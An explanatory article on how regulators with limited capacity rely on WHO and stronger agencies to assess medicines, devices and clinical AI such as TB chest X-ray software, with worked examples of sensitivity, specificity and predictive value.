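# Regulatory reliance for medical AI in countries with limited regulatory capacity

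## Regulators, medical devices and how clinical AI reaches a decision

In regulatory reliance, a regulator of medical products gives significant weight to an assessment by a stronger agency or by the World Health Organization (WHO), but stays responsible for its own decision. Small agencies handle many medicines and vaccines this way. They now also have to decide about clinical AI, meaning machine-learning software that helps detect, diagnose, predict or treat disease. The products range from programs that score X-rays to programs that advise nurses on treatment.

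How far reliance can extend to clinical AI depends on what a regulator has to judge and how the software's output leads to a decision about a patient. Tuberculosis (TB) is the best-documented case. TB detection software scores a digital chest X-ray for signs of the disease, which makes it attractive where radiologists are scarce. WHO (2026) announced in September that it would extend prequalification to new TB screening technologies. Prequalification is an assessment of quality, safety and performance that UN buyers and many national regulators draw on.

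### Before and after a product goes on sale

Khadem Broojerdi, Sillo and colleagues (2020), in *The World Health Organization Global Benchmarking Tool*, call national regulators the gatekeepers of the medical supply chain. Regulators do more than control what enters that chain. Chiku, Maruta and colleagues, in *Medical Devises Regulation in Zimbabwe*, define eight functions that WHO examines when it evaluates an agency, beginning with the laws and institutions that give the agency its powers.

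Most of the remaining functions start before a product reaches patients. The regulator authorises clinical trials and can stop them. It licenses and inspects the firms that make, import or distribute medical products. A laboratory checks whether a product performs as the manufacturer claims. If the product meets the requirements, the regulator issues a marketing authorisation, also called registration.

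Once a product is on sale, the most important regulatory functions are vigilance and market surveillance. Vigilance means collecting reports of harm and malfunction, finding the cause and preventing a repeat. Market surveillance means checking that products in shops and hospitals still comply with the rules. Regulators also continue inspections and laboratory testing, since a factory that passed an audit five years ago may have changed its suppliers.

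Agencies designed most of these systems for physical goods. A chemist can dissolve a tablet, measure what is in it, and repeat the test on next year's batch. But the main way to test a program that scores X-rays is to run it on images from patients whose true condition is known and count the errors, so a regulator needs suitable images and people who can interpret the results.

### Why software can be a medical device

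Whether a product is legally a medical device depends on its purpose. The definition that Chiku and colleagues cite covers instruments, implants, reagents and software used for a specific medical purpose. In its model framework for device regulation, WHO recommends that countries write harmonised definitions of this sort into binding law, drawing on guidance from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators. The forum defines "software as a medical device" as software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a piece of medical hardware. A program on an ordinary laptop can qualify, but the code that drives an X-ray machine does not, because regulators treat it as part of the machine.

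A product's intended use is its maker's statement of what the product is for, who will use it, on whom and where, and it helps determine whether the product is regulated as a medical device. A phone application that counts steps to encourage walking is usually not a medical device. A version sold to detect irregular heart rhythms usually is, even if the two share most of their code. A general-purpose chatbot whose maker disclaims any medical use can fall outside device law altogether, even if nurses consult it every day.

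Intended use also determines what the regulator's decision covers. If a manufacturer states that its program flags possible TB on frontal digital chest X-rays of adults, for confirmation by a laboratory test, authorisation on that basis does not cover using the program in children or using its score to judge whether treatment is working. Intended use also helps to set the product's risk class, and regulators generally review higher-risk products in more depth. A false alarm that leads to a further test can do less harm than a wrong drug dose set by a program with nobody checking.

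### How WHO grades regulators

WHO compares agencies using its Global Benchmarking Tool, a long checklist that assessors work through function by function. The tool grew out of assessments of regulatory systems that WHO began in 1997 with indicators for vaccine programmes, according to *The WHO global benchmarking tool (GBT)*, a page by PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. Assessors grade each item by how fully the country has put it into practice, and the results place the agency at one of four maturity levels.

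At level 1, some elements of a regulatory system exist. At level 2, the system is still evolving and only partly performs the essential functions. A level 3 system is stable, well-functioning and integrated, and a level 4 system is advanced and keeps improving. For the purposes of reliance, an agency at level 1 or 2 has low capacity because it cannot yet carry out all the essential functions by itself.

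*Identifying and costing common gaps in Central and West Africa pharmaceutical regulation* (Alfonso, N'Jambong and colleagues, 2024) analyses self-assessments that ten agencies completed with WHO's help in 2020 and 2021, using the 196 items that lead up to level 3 for medicines. All ten agencies scored themselves at level 1 or 2. For 152 of the items, at least half of the countries had not fully implemented the requirement. The resulting plans contained 1,603 recommendations at a rough estimated cost of US$60 million, two-thirds of it for equipment, recruitment and infrastructure. That is about US$6 million per country for medicines alone, and it does not include hiring anyone who can evaluate software.

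Few countries have closed such gaps. According to WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026), an annual report, 19 countries were at level 3 or 4 in December 2025. WHO (2026) added Kazakhstan in April. Mozambique followed in August, according to a WHO release reprinted in WebWire's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection*. That makes 21 countries as of 24 August, the date of WHO's *List of National Regulatory Authorities (NRAs)* (2026), provided no other country moved up or down in between. This total excludes most of the richest countries, whose agencies WHO recognises by a separate route. With those included, WHO counted 62 member states in December 2025, about a third of its membership.

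Regulatory capacity is most limited in Africa. WHO's *Progress report on the implementation of the Regional strategy* (2025) lists 37 of the 47 countries in WHO's African Region at level 1 and seven at level 3 as of mid-2025. Ethiopia and Mozambique have since reached level 3. The report also shows that market surveillance is a weak point. Up to 46 of the 47 countries could assess the quality of medical products, but only 25 regularly carried out market surveillance of all of them.

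### What the levels leave out

WHO awarded these levels for medicines and vaccines, so they do not certify that an agency can assess an infusion pump, let alone a neural network. An agency's capacity to regulate devices can be much lower, as in Zimbabwe. Chiku and colleagues benchmarked the country's medicines authority for devices between June and August 2022 and placed it at level 1. The agency scored 88% for laboratory testing but 44% for registration, 40% for market surveillance and 27% for vigilance, and the only devices it regulated were condoms and gloves. By 2025, WHO had rated the same agency at level 3 for medicines. The two assessments are some years apart, so part of the gap may reflect progress in between. However, the agency would need to make a great deal of progress to move from regulating gloves to regulating diagnostic software.

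WHO added devices to its published benchmarking tool for regulators only in 2025, and WHO (2026) announced in March that Singapore had become the first country to reach level 4 for them. A device level covers all devices, including ones as simple as thermometers, so even level 4 does not certify skill with machine learning in particular. In July WHO (2026) issued an interim list of authorities whose device work others may consider relying on. It has 12 entries, one of them the European network, and none is from a low-income country or from Africa.

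Nobody seems to have counted how many low-income countries have working device regulation. The nearest figure is WHO's for the African Region, which includes many middle-income countries. The share of states there with an authority mandated to regulate devices rose from 51% in 2021 to 85% in 2025. But an agency may have this legal power and hardly use it. Zimbabwe's authority was already the country's designated regulator when it covered only condoms and gloves. Most of the region's agencies have regulated medicines longer than anything else, yet 37 of the 47 are at level 1 for medicines, so the share that can evaluate a device must be far below 85%.

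### From an image to a referral

Such an evaluation would have to examine how the tool is trained and how it is used. Developers of a typical tool train a neural network on a large collection of chest X-rays labelled with, for example, whether the patient turned out to have TB. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its output separates patients with TB from those without as well as possible. In the clinic, a radiographer takes an X-ray and the software processes it to produce a score, often between 0 and 1 or between 0 and 100.

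The score ranks images by how strongly they resemble those of TB patients in the training data. Unless the maker has calibrated it on similar patients, a score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance of disease.

The threshold is the score above which the clinic sends a person for further testing, which for TB is usually a laboratory test on sputum. People who score below it normally go home. Manufacturers often suggest a threshold, but whoever runs the screening programme chooses it, and changing it changes who gets tested even though the software stays the same.

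Any threshold produces two kinds of error, and two measures keep track of them:

- Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags. At 90%, it misses one patient in ten.
- Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. At 70%, three healthy people in ten get a false alarm.

Measuring sensitivity and specificity requires an independent diagnosis of who is really ill, and errors in that diagnosis distort both figures. A lower threshold catches more patients but causes more false alarms, and a higher one does the reverse.

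Since each threshold gives a different pair of figures, researchers often summarise a tool by the area under the curve. They plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every threshold and measure the area under the resulting curve. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly. The measure is useful for comparing products, but a clinic works at one threshold, and two tools with the same area can perform quite differently there.

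### The same tool in two places

A nurse with a flagged patient wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that this person is ill. That is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease. Its counterpart, the negative predictive value, is the share of unflagged people who do not. Both depend on prevalence, the proportion of the people screened who have the disease:

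positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Imagine that a tool with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity is used to screen 10,000 people in each of two settings, one where 10% have TB and one where 1% do. The first might be a clinic for people with a long-standing cough, and the second a door-to-door campaign in a district with a lot of TB.

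| Per 10,000 people screened | 10% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 1,000 | 100 |
| True alarms | 900 | 90 |
| Missed patients | 100 | 10 |
| False alarms | 2,700 | 2,970 |
| Total flagged | 3,600 | 3,060 |
| Positive predictive value | 25% | about 3% |
| Negative predictive value | 98.4% | 99.9% |

With the same software at the same threshold, one flagged person in four has TB in the clinic, compared with one in 34 in the campaign. People with the disease are three times as likely to be flagged as people without it (90% against 30%), so a flag triples the odds of disease in any setting. Odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 3 in the clinic, and odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 33 in the campaign. This assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places, which they may not be.

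The negative predictive value can mislead in the other direction, by making the test look better than it is. It was 99.9% in the campaign, but 99% of the people screened did not have TB.

A programme that cannot afford 3,060 laboratory tests to find 90 patients could raise the threshold. Suppose this changes the tool's sensitivity to 80% and its specificity to 85%. At 1% prevalence it would then flag 80 people with TB and 1,485 without, and the positive predictive value would rise to about 5%. Laboratory tests would fall by almost half, while the number of missed patients would double from 10 to 20. A district laboratory that can run 50 tests a day would need 31 working days instead of 61. Whether that is worth ten more missed patients depends on the laboratory's other work and on the chance that those patients come back when they get sicker, and an agency abroad cannot know either.

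## How reliance works for medicines and what it assumes

An agency abroad can examine a product, though it cannot choose a clinic's threshold. Small regulators have long used such examinations to register medicines. In 1969 WHO introduced a certificate that assures importing countries of a medicine's quality. As of 2021, Benin, Cameroon, Haiti and others accepted it in place of some or all of their own review.

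WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) recommends, as a general principle, that regulators rely on the work of other regulators. An agency that does not repeat work done elsewhere can put its staff on tasks that regulators abroad cannot do for it, such as collecting reports of harm and checking what local pharmacies sell.

### Reliance, recognition and work-sharing

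WHO (2021) distinguishes reliance, in which an agency still makes its own decision, from recognition, in which it accepts another authority's decision. Recognition makes further assessment unnecessary and usually needs a binding legal basis. In work-sharing, several agencies carry out one task together, for example by dividing up the review of a dossier, the data a manufacturer submits. An abridged pathway uses reliance in place of all or part of the usual review.

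Lenacapavir, a long-acting injection that prevents HIV infection, shows how these differ. The European Medicines Agency assessed it in 2025 under a procedure for products meant for use outside the European Union. Roldão Santos (2025), in *Facilitated Regulatory Pathways through Reliance*, lists 11 African countries in which the maker, Gilead, then sought registration with the help of the European reports. Zambia was one of them. Its agency could in principle have handled the application in any of these ways:

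| Approach | What Zambia's agency would do |
|---|---|
| Full review | Assess the whole dossier itself |
| Work-sharing | Divide the dossier with neighbouring agencies, discuss the findings, then decide for itself |
| Abridged review | Read the European reports and study only the data that matter locally, such as stability in heat |
| Verification | Check that the product is the one the Europeans assessed, and little else |
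| Recognition | Accept the European conclusion without assessing anything |

WHO treats recognition as a special, more formal kind of reliance. The difference matters in practice because under recognition it is possible that nobody in the importing country has read the assessment.

Zambia used reliance to approve lenacapavir on 4 November 2025, after 12 working days. Zimbabwe took 18 working days. Gilead had applied separately to South Africa in March, while the European review was still under way, and South Africa approved the drug at the end of October. Reliance let Zambia's smaller agency avoid a review lasting months and finish about a week after South Africa's.

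### From prequalification to national registration

For many products, the reference authority is WHO, although it is not a regulator and its prequalification does not authorise a product for sale. WHO's *Prequalification of health products* (2026) dates the programme to 1987, when it helped UNICEF buy vaccines. WHO added medicines in 2001, at first for HIV, and by the end of 2025 it had listed more than 1,700 products, including diagnostic tests and bed nets.

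A manufacturer can apply only if WHO has declared that type of product eligible. WHO's assessors then review the dossier and the labelling, inspect the factories and, for some types of product, have samples tested. If the product meets the requirements, WHO lists it and UN agencies can buy it. After listing, WHO continues inspections and follows up complaints and recalls.

A listed medicine still needs registration in each country. The Collaborative Registration Procedure, which WHO first piloted in June 2012, links the two. The version that WHO (2016) published for medicines and vaccines works as follows:

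1. The national regulator signs a participation agreement and normally names up to three staff members who may open WHO's confidential reports.
2. The manufacturer applies to that regulator with the technical dossier that WHO approved, and consents to WHO sharing its reports.
3. The regulator decides whether to use the procedure for this product.
4. Within 30 days of the manufacturer's consent, WHO posts its assessment, inspection and laboratory reports on a restricted website.
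5. The regulator checks that the product is the same, looks at what is specific to the country, and decides within 90 days. The clock stops while the manufacturer answers questions.
6. Within another 30 days the regulator reports its decision to WHO, with reasons if it departed from WHO's conclusions.

These are calendar days, and WHO expected most decisions within 60. WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for medical products*, a more general overview, gives a target of 90 working days, or about four months.

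WHO and national regulators continue to exchange information after registration. When WHO accepts a change to a product, such as a new factory, the manufacturer has 30 days to submit the change to the national regulators whose rules cover such changes. If WHO suspends or delists a product, it tells every regulator that registered the product this way and gives the reasons. Regulators tell WHO when they withdraw a registration.

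Collaborative registration did not originally cover medicines that WHO had prequalified largely on the strength of a strict regulator's approval. WHO's *Procedure to enable national registration of products prequalified based on SRA approval* (2025) notes that most of the first prequalified products came by this route. WHO had no full reports of its own on these products to share, so national regulators could see that a product was on the list but not the reasoning behind it. The 2025 procedure extends collaborative registration to them. A parallel version, for products that a strict regulator has approved, lets that regulator's reports reach national agencies through WHO. By November 2025, this parallel version had agreements covering 65 countries and the Caribbean Community, and Zambia used it for lenacapavir.

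### WHO as the relying party

WHO's handling of a TB test shows how much work can remain when it relies on another regulator. Xpert MTB/RIF Ultra is a cartridge test that detects the DNA of TB bacteria in sputum, along with mutations that make the bacteria resistant to rifampicin, one of the main TB drugs. A clinic can use such a test to confirm or rule out TB in someone flagged by X-ray software. WHO (2024) announced the test's prequalification in December 2024, the first for a TB diagnostic, and named Singapore's Health Sciences Authority as the regulator of record.

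The maker, Cepheid, has more than one regulatory version of the test. WHO (2025) found no substantial differences in design, manufacturing or performance between the version it was listing and the one on Singapore's device register, so the test qualified for a shortened review.

The shortened review still involved considerable work. WHO staff and outside experts reviewed the dossier. Inspectors assessed the manufacturer's quality system from documents. For a WHO report on the Californian factory, these included two audits by the certification body BSI. South Africa's National Institute for Communicable Diseases ran laboratory tests for WHO and found that Ultra detected 11 resistance mutations but missed two others, which lie outside the regions the test targets. WHO waived the clinical evaluation because its protocol compares other TB tests with Ultra, a reason that can apply to very few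 products.

A regulator that relies on this listing also relies indirectly on Singapore. WHO recommends going back to the original assessment where possible, though it accepts such chains. The two missed mutations are a good reason to read the report as well as the listing. In a country where either mutation is common, the test would miss some patients with resistant TB, who could then start on a drug that does not work for them.

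### Regional review

Agencies can also pool their own work. In October 2013 the heads of the Zambian, Zimbabwean, Botswanan and Namibian agencies launched a joint review scheme named ZAZIBONA after the four countries. *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa* traces the scheme to long backlogs, trouble keeping staff and a lack of people able to assess some types of product. All 16 countries of the Southern African Development Community now take part, although not all are active.

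In ZaZiBoNa, assessors from several countries review a dossier together and issue a recommendation, and each country then makes its own decision. *Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa* reports that by October 2019 the assessors had considered 289 products, 95% of them generics, and finished 203. Of those 203, applicants withdrew 24%, 56% received a positive recommendation, and 20% received a negative one, which shows that the assessors do more than endorse approvals made elsewhere.

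ZAZIBONA's weakness is that it has no legal authority. *Evaluation of the Good Review Practices of Countries* describes national agencies sending a company questions about the same product at different times, which reduces the benefit of applying to them all at once.

The African Medicines Agency is meant to do something similar for the whole continent. It became operational in Kigali in October 2025 (Adepoju, 2026, *Africa's New Medicines Regulator Wants to be More than Another Approval Channel*). Before that, an African Union programme tested a procedure in which experts assess a product once and put it on a continental list that national regulators can use. The pilot ran from November 2023 to October 2025 (EMA, *African Medicines Agency (African Union)*). The first five listings were the vaccine Easy Six, two presentations of the HPV vaccine Gardasil 9, and the cancer drugs Keytruda and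 Bavencio (African Newspage, 2025).

PATH's *Africa's medicines regulation gains momentum with landmark Green Book listings* presents the Green Book listings as a sign that Africa is increasingly able to evaluate products independently. The listings are a fairly easy test of that ability, since US and European regulators had approved Gardasil 9 and both cancer drugs years earlier. In February 2026 South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA, published its *African Medicines Agency (AMA) Continental Listing Procedure*, which lets it rely on the AMA's assessments.

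In October 2026 the agency swore in seven expert committees. One covers medical devices and emerging diagnostic technologies, according to Cameroon Tribune's *Production de médicaments*, so clinical AI may eventually come before it.

### Choosing whom to rely on

For years, WHO and many buyers relied on "stringent regulatory authorities". Under WHO's definition, an agency qualified if, before 23 October 2015, it was a member or observer of an international council that harmonises drug requirements, or had a binding recognition agreement with a member. This covered the regulators of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Switzerland, Canada, Australia and a few others. Singapore's regulator did not qualify, however well it performed.

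WHO has replaced the term with "WHO Listed Authority". To be listed, an agency must meet the relevant indicators in WHO's benchmarking and then pass a performance evaluation for a stated scope of work (WHO, 2025). The first three agencies listed were those of Singapore, South Korea and Switzerland, according to Citeline's *First Three Medicine Regulators Gain ‘WHO-Listed Authority’ Status*.

All the former stringent authorities are now WHO Listed Authorities, and BioSpectrum Asia's *Australia and Indonesia achieve WHO Listed Authority status in medical products regulation* counts 41 listed authorities from 39 countries. Indonesia's is the first from a middle-income country to qualify as a standalone agency. WHO also intends to use reliance more widely in its own prequalification of medicines, and its *PQT pathways for products approved by WLAs ML3 ML4 NRAs* (2025) describes plans to work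 with agencies at maturity level 3 or 4 as well as listed ones.

The change gives a relying authority evidence of how a reference authority performs, which is a better reason to trust it. But a listing covers only its stated scope, so a listing for medicines does not carry over to devices, and neither does a maturity level for medicines.

### Effects on approval times

Most of the available figures suggest that reliance speeds up registration, but they come from different clocks:

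| Route | What the figure covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative procedure, products approved by strict regulators (Roldão Santos) | Median to registration in each year from 2021 to 2025, including the company's own time | 76 to 131 working days |
| Collaborative procedure, diagnostic tests (WHO) | Average for 38 national registrations | 71 days |
| ZAZIBONA, 2014 to 2019 | Median to a joint recommendation in each year, without national steps before and after | 5 to 18 months |
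| African continental listing | From listing to national approval | Under 3 months, some in 2 weeks |

The diagnostics figure comes from a WHO progress update, which also lists 41 participating regulators. The ZAZIBONA range is in *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry*. *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa* reports that the scheme had assessed 333 dossiers by December 2021, with an overall median of 12 months. The continental figure is from DIA Global Forum's *Around the Globe*.

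Comparisons with ordinary national review are less exact. In *An overview of WHO Prequalification*, the think tank Rethink Priorities estimates a median of 90 days for prequalified products under the collaborative procedure, against about two years without it. DIA Global Forum gives 24 to 48 months as the usual time in some of the countries that used the continental listing. Most regulators in a survey cited by Roldão Santos said that the collaborative procedure had cut about 180 days from registration. *Evaluation of the Performance of the South Africa Regulatory Agency* found that the median for new active substances in South Africa was almost five times ZAZIBONA's 330 days, but that figure is ZAZIBONA's target, not its measured time.

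None of these is a controlled comparison. Companies choose which products to put through a reliance route and in which countries, and they have an incentive to choose strong dossiers and cooperative agencies. The survey relies on regulators' own estimates. The figure for the continental listing leaves out the time the joint assessment took, and Zambia's 12 days leave out the European assessment. A fair test would submit similar products to the same agency with and without reliance, and nobody appears to have done that.

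Still, selection canneasily explain a gap as large as that between a few months and two years, and reliance should be faster because the relying authority skips most of the work. The size of the saving is much less certain, and it can shrink in practice. No company in the industry survey in *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive* received its joint report within the promised time, and countries differed in how readily they adopted ZAZIBONA's recommendations.

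### Four conditions

A faster decision is only an improvement if the borrowed assessment answers the question that the relying authority has to decide. That requires four things:

- Relevance: the reference authority assessed the use that the relying country has in mind.
- Sameness: the product on sale locally is the one that the reference authority assessed.
- Transfer: the product performs locally as it did where it was tested.
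- Access: the relying authority can see the assessment and hears about later problems.

WHO's guidance contains all four assumptions, though not as a list under these names. If one fails, the others cannot make up for it. A complete and honest report is of little use if it concerns an earlier version of the product, and proof that the product is identical does not help if the assessors studied a different group of patients.

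WHO's assessment of a prequalified generic HIV tablet is almost certainly relevant to a country registering it, because WHO assesses such medicines for use in that kind of country. Relevance is less certain when a regulator relies on an approval granted for European patients, who may rarely have malaria or take the same other medicines as local patients. In such cases WHO expects the manufacturer to supply evidence that the benefits still outweigh the risks.

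Whether two tablets are the same product depends on fixed facts that can be checked. Under the collaborative procedure, they are the same if they share a dossier, a manufacturing chain, specifications for the active ingredient and the finished tablet, and essential product information such as dose and warnings. The brand name and the language of the label may differ. A laboratory can test a batch against the specification, and every important change of supplier or process requires a formal application. The registered tablet can still come to differ from the prequalified one if the manufacturer reports a change to one authority and not the other, so the procedure requires regulators and the manufacturer to tell WHO when that happens.

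One country's assessment of a medicine can apply in another because the same dose of the same molecule has much the same effect in most people, wherever they live. Climate is the best-known exception, since heat and humidity break tablets down. The manufacturer has to show that its product lasts under local conditions, but this takes only one extra set of data, which a laboratory anywhere can produce. Common local diseases and other medicines people take can also matter, but assessors usually know which ones to look for. The accuracy of an AI program that reads X-rays depends on many more local conditions, including the machine and the person who takes the image.

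In principle, the regulator has good access to information, since it gets the full reports and is told of suspensions. But this access depends on the manufacturer, who can leave the procedure at any time. The regulator must then stop using the information that WHO disclosed about the product. If the regulator never reviewed the medicine itself, it would still be responsible for the registration but could no longer consult the basis for it.

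The conditions therefore largely hold for a tablet, for reasons that do not depend on how good the relying authority is. The authority needs to compare two dossiers, judge a stability study and act on a warning, which is a much smaller task than evaluating a medicine from scratch.

### Objections to reliance

Assessors who only read other people's reviews may lose the ability to carry out their own, or never acquire it. WHO says that relying well takes skill, and that agencies should use reliance to build capacity, not to cut their budgets. WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines* describes WHO's reports as examples that show national staff what assessment to international standards looks like. The European and Swiss procedures for medicines used abroad let experts from the countries concerned observe and take part. ZAZIBONA held 16 training sessions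 in its first six years. In October 2026 the African Medicines Agency opened a hub to identify skills gaps and coordinate training, as reported in allAfrica's *African Medicines Agency Opens Key Regulatory Hubs in Kigali* (2026).

Training of this kind could plausibly work, but there is little evidence that it does. WHO encourages agencies to measure the effects of reliance and suggests tracking costs saved, products reaching the market, time taken and staff moved to higher-risk work. An agency could do well on all of these measures while its assessors lost the ability to review a dossier.

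Another objection is that reliance makes poorer countries dependent on richer ones. WHO insists that each country still makes its own decision, and the collaborative procedure lets an agency refuse a product that WHO has prequalified. Delese Mimi Darko, head of the African Medicines Agency, likewise writes in *Building Africa's Pharmaceutical Future Starts With Regulation* (The New Times, 2026) that simpler routes to African markets do not replace national regulators or remove sovereignty.

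An agency that relies on another's assessment keeps the legal power to decide, but it also needs the means to disagree. If it cannot evaluate a clinical trial, it can object to a label or a storage claim but hardly to the central finding that a drug works. When 20 agencies rely on one assessment, they also share any error in it, which separate reviews might have caught. But in many countries the realistic alternative is a backlog or a weak review, and for a tablet that meets the four conditions, a good shared assessment is very probably safer than either.

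Reliance is hardest for products that no strong regulator has a reason to assess, because the disease is rare in its own country. Special procedures fill part of this gap. Under the procedure that covered lenacapavir, the European Medicines Agency gives a scientific opinion on a medicine meant for use outside the European Union, with experts nominated by WHO and by regulators in the countries concerned. Switzerland has a similar procedure. WHO's own list concentrates on HIV, malaria, TB and other diseases that matter to UN buyers. Since 2022, WHO has also assessed snake antivenoms, which it says no other authority oversees.

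All of these depend on someone choosing to include the product, and many products are not eligible for prequalification. That is why *Evaluation of the Review Models and Approval Timelines of Countries*, a study of six southern African agencies, recommends that the agencies build the capacity to fully review any new medicine that no reference agency has approved. Reliance can free some staff for this, but they must first know how to do a full review.

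## Reliance rules for medical devices and AI software

A medicines agency that relies on another agency usually avoids a review it would otherwise carry out, but a device regulator may not carry out such reviews at all. Tomlinson writes in *SAHPRA moves to regulate medical devices* that South Africa's regulator, with a few exceptions, does not assess whether devices are safe and work as they should. In such a country, a foreign approval may be the only regulatory assessment a device ever gets.

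### Reliance as an early step

WHO's Global Model Regulatory Framework is a template for national device law. It recommends that countries start with basic controls, such as a legal definition of a device, and add more demanding ones later, because many lack both the money and the expertise to go straight from minimal rules to a comprehensive system.

In the 2017 edition, WHO put a legal basis for reliance and recognition first among the basic controls on devices before sale, ahead of rules on labelling, advertising and manufacturers' quality management systems. A quality management system is the set of procedures a company uses to design, make and check its products and handle complaints.

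WHO published a major revision of the framework in May 2023. *Update from the World Health Organization* (Sillo and Prat, 2023) describes a new chapter on regulatory pathways, which separates assessment based on reliance from ordinary assessment by risk class. Another pathway covers donated devices and could apply to software that a charity gives to a hospital.

Starting with reliance makes sense for an agency that has no device assessors, but the agency then uses other people's assessments when it is least able to judge them. This probably does little harm with a thermometer, which works in much the same way everywhere. With software whose accuracy depends on the patients and the X-ray machine, a new agency may not know which questions the foreign assessment left open.

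WHO has also extended its collaborative registration procedure to in vitro diagnostics, which test samples from the body, such as blood or sputum. The first five regulators signed up in 2019. Sillo and Prat counted nine tests registered this way in 2022, and Prat (2026), in *World Health Organization Update*, reports 41 registrations for 2025. The procedure for diagnostics does not fit software that reads X-rays, because that software does not test a sample. Kijo (2025), in *Updates from WHO*, lists a plan to expand collaborative registration to medical devices that mature regulators have assessed, which could bring in clinical AI.

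### Choosing a reference authority for devices

The *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs*, issued by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) in February 2026, is the most detailed guidance on setting up a reliance programme for devices. It uses the same categories as WHO does for medicines: work-sharing, abridged review and recognition. It lets each agency combine them and choose a different reference authority for each task.

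IMDRF recommends that an agency base reliance on its device law, not its medicines law. An agency can start using reliance before its law is ideal. In one of IMDRF's examples, the law allows an agency to accept foreign audits of manufacturers but not foreign reviews of a device's technical documents. The agency recognises the audits straight away, shortens its own document reviews, and works on changing the law. IMDRF also advises keeping reliance voluntary, with another route open to manufacturers.

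An annex gives five questions to ask about a possible reference authority:

1. How does it define and classify medical devices?
2. What levels of control and enforcement does it apply?
3. What must a manufacturer submit, and how and by whom is it assessed?
4. How does the authority communicate its decisions, and in how much detail?
5. Could anything else affect the programme, such as liability law, the population, clinical practice or the setting in which people use the device?

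The order of the questions suits most devices better than clinical AI. A tool's performance on local patients can determine whether it is worth using, yet population and setting come up only at the end of the fifth question. An agency assessing AI would do better to ask about them first. The fifth question is also the only one the agency cannot answer by studying the reference authority, because it concerns the agency's own country.

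An agency can rely on another authority's assessment of a device only if one exists. IMDRF gives the example of an agency with four risk classes that wants to rely on one with three. The reference authority exempts low-risk devices from registration, so there is no assessment of them to rely on, and the relying agency limits the programme to moderate and high-risk devices. The same problem can arise with software if the reference authority puts it in a lower class or does not treat it as a device.

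IMDRF also suggests considering how many other regulators rely on an authority. This test is convenient, but it is a poor one if those regulators also chose the authority because others relied on it. Many agencies could then rely on one authority without any of them having checked how it assesses software.

Countries choosing authorities to rely on can also consult WHO's interim list of 12 device authorities. Anvisa (2026), in *The World Health Organization publishes list containing regulatory authorities for medical devices*, presents its own place on the list as recognition of its capacity to supervise devices. Eglovitch (2026), in *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators*, describes the listed bodies in similar terms. However, WHO compiled the list from authorities that its prequalification team already recognised and members of IMDRF's management committee, and plans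 to evaluate their performance later. An interim listing for devices is therefore weaker evidence of regulatory capacity than a full WHO listing for medicines. WHO has also yet to define the precise scope of each authority's listing, including whether it will treat software separately.

### Proving that two devices are the same

IMDRF points to Brazil's definition of an "essentially identical" device for checking sameness. Under this definition, the local device and the one the reference authority approved must have the same technical specifications (composition and physical, chemical, mechanical, electrical and biological properties), intended use, manufacturer, manufacturing process, and safety and performance study results.

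None of those properties identifies a version of a program. Two versions of an X-ray tool from the same company, with the same intended use, could differ only in the weights of their neural networks. Requiring identical study results might reveal the difference, but only if the manufacturer had repeated its studies on the new version. Regulators can fill this gap by asking for the version number and a record of changes, which Brazil's definition does not rule out.

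Regulators also tend to have less access to the assessment for devices. In WHO's collaborative procedure, the national regulator receives full assessment reports. IMDRF advises agencies to use public information first, then documents from the manufacturer, and to negotiate an agreement with the reference authority only if these are not enough. Such agreements take a long time, and some authorities may be unable to sign one. IMDRF notes that an agency can rely on another without the other's active participation. This makes reliance possible for small agencies with little bargaining power, but they may know the result of an assessment and very little about the reasons for it.

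### Programmes in use

Working programmes differ mainly in how much the relying authority still reads. The table follows IMDRF's descriptions.

| Programme | What the regulator relies on | What the applicant supplies | What the regulator still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, abridged route | Approval by an authority it recognises | Proof of approval and summarised technical documents | Shortened assessment, with a check that the intended use has no essential differences |
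| Brazil, optimised review | Approval and reports from an authority it treats as equivalent | Declaration of eligibility, and an approval document that identifies the device, maker, intended use and instructions | Confirms that the device is essentially identical, then decides |
| Australia, recognition | Authorisation by agencies on a list in Australian law | Evidence of that authorisation | Audits some applications, depending on risk class, technology and foreign safety data |
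| Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) | One audit of the manufacturer | Audit report or certificate | Assesses the device itself, by whatever route it uses |

Singapore, Brazil and Australia can ask for more information or audit an application. IMDRF's accounts of the Singaporean and Brazilian routes include no standing requirement for evidence from local patients.

Unlike the other programmes, MDSAP covers audits of manufacturers. A recognised auditing organisation inspects a manufacturer once, and all the participating regulators can use the report. The regulators jointly decide which organisations may carry out audits and reassess them every year. After a pilot from 2014 to 2016, they judged the approach workable. Agencies with affiliate status can use the reports without taking part in the oversight. By September 2023, 18 of the 33 companies with active applications to WHO for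 prequalification of diagnostics were in MDSAP, according to Sillo and Prat.

Factory audits are probably the safest thing for a small agency to rely on, since their findings do not depend on where patients live. For clinical AI, though, an audit can establish only that a company follows sound procedures, such as documenting its training data and testing each version before release. Finding out whether the data included patients like those in rural Zambia requires a review of the product itself.

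### How Singapore went from relying to being relied on

Singapore's experience offers some evidence on the worry that reliance makes assessors less skilled. Officials from its Health Sciences Authority described that experience at a workshop in Bangkok in December 2025, as reported in *From Concept To Practice* by APACMed, an industry association that helped organise the event. The authority first used assessments from a few established regulators for a limited range of purposes. Its reviewers still examined selected parts of each application so that they could follow the reasoning and learn from it. As their confidence grew, the authority reviewed less and moved staff to other work. Some staff had feared losing their skills, and managers had to work to change their minds.

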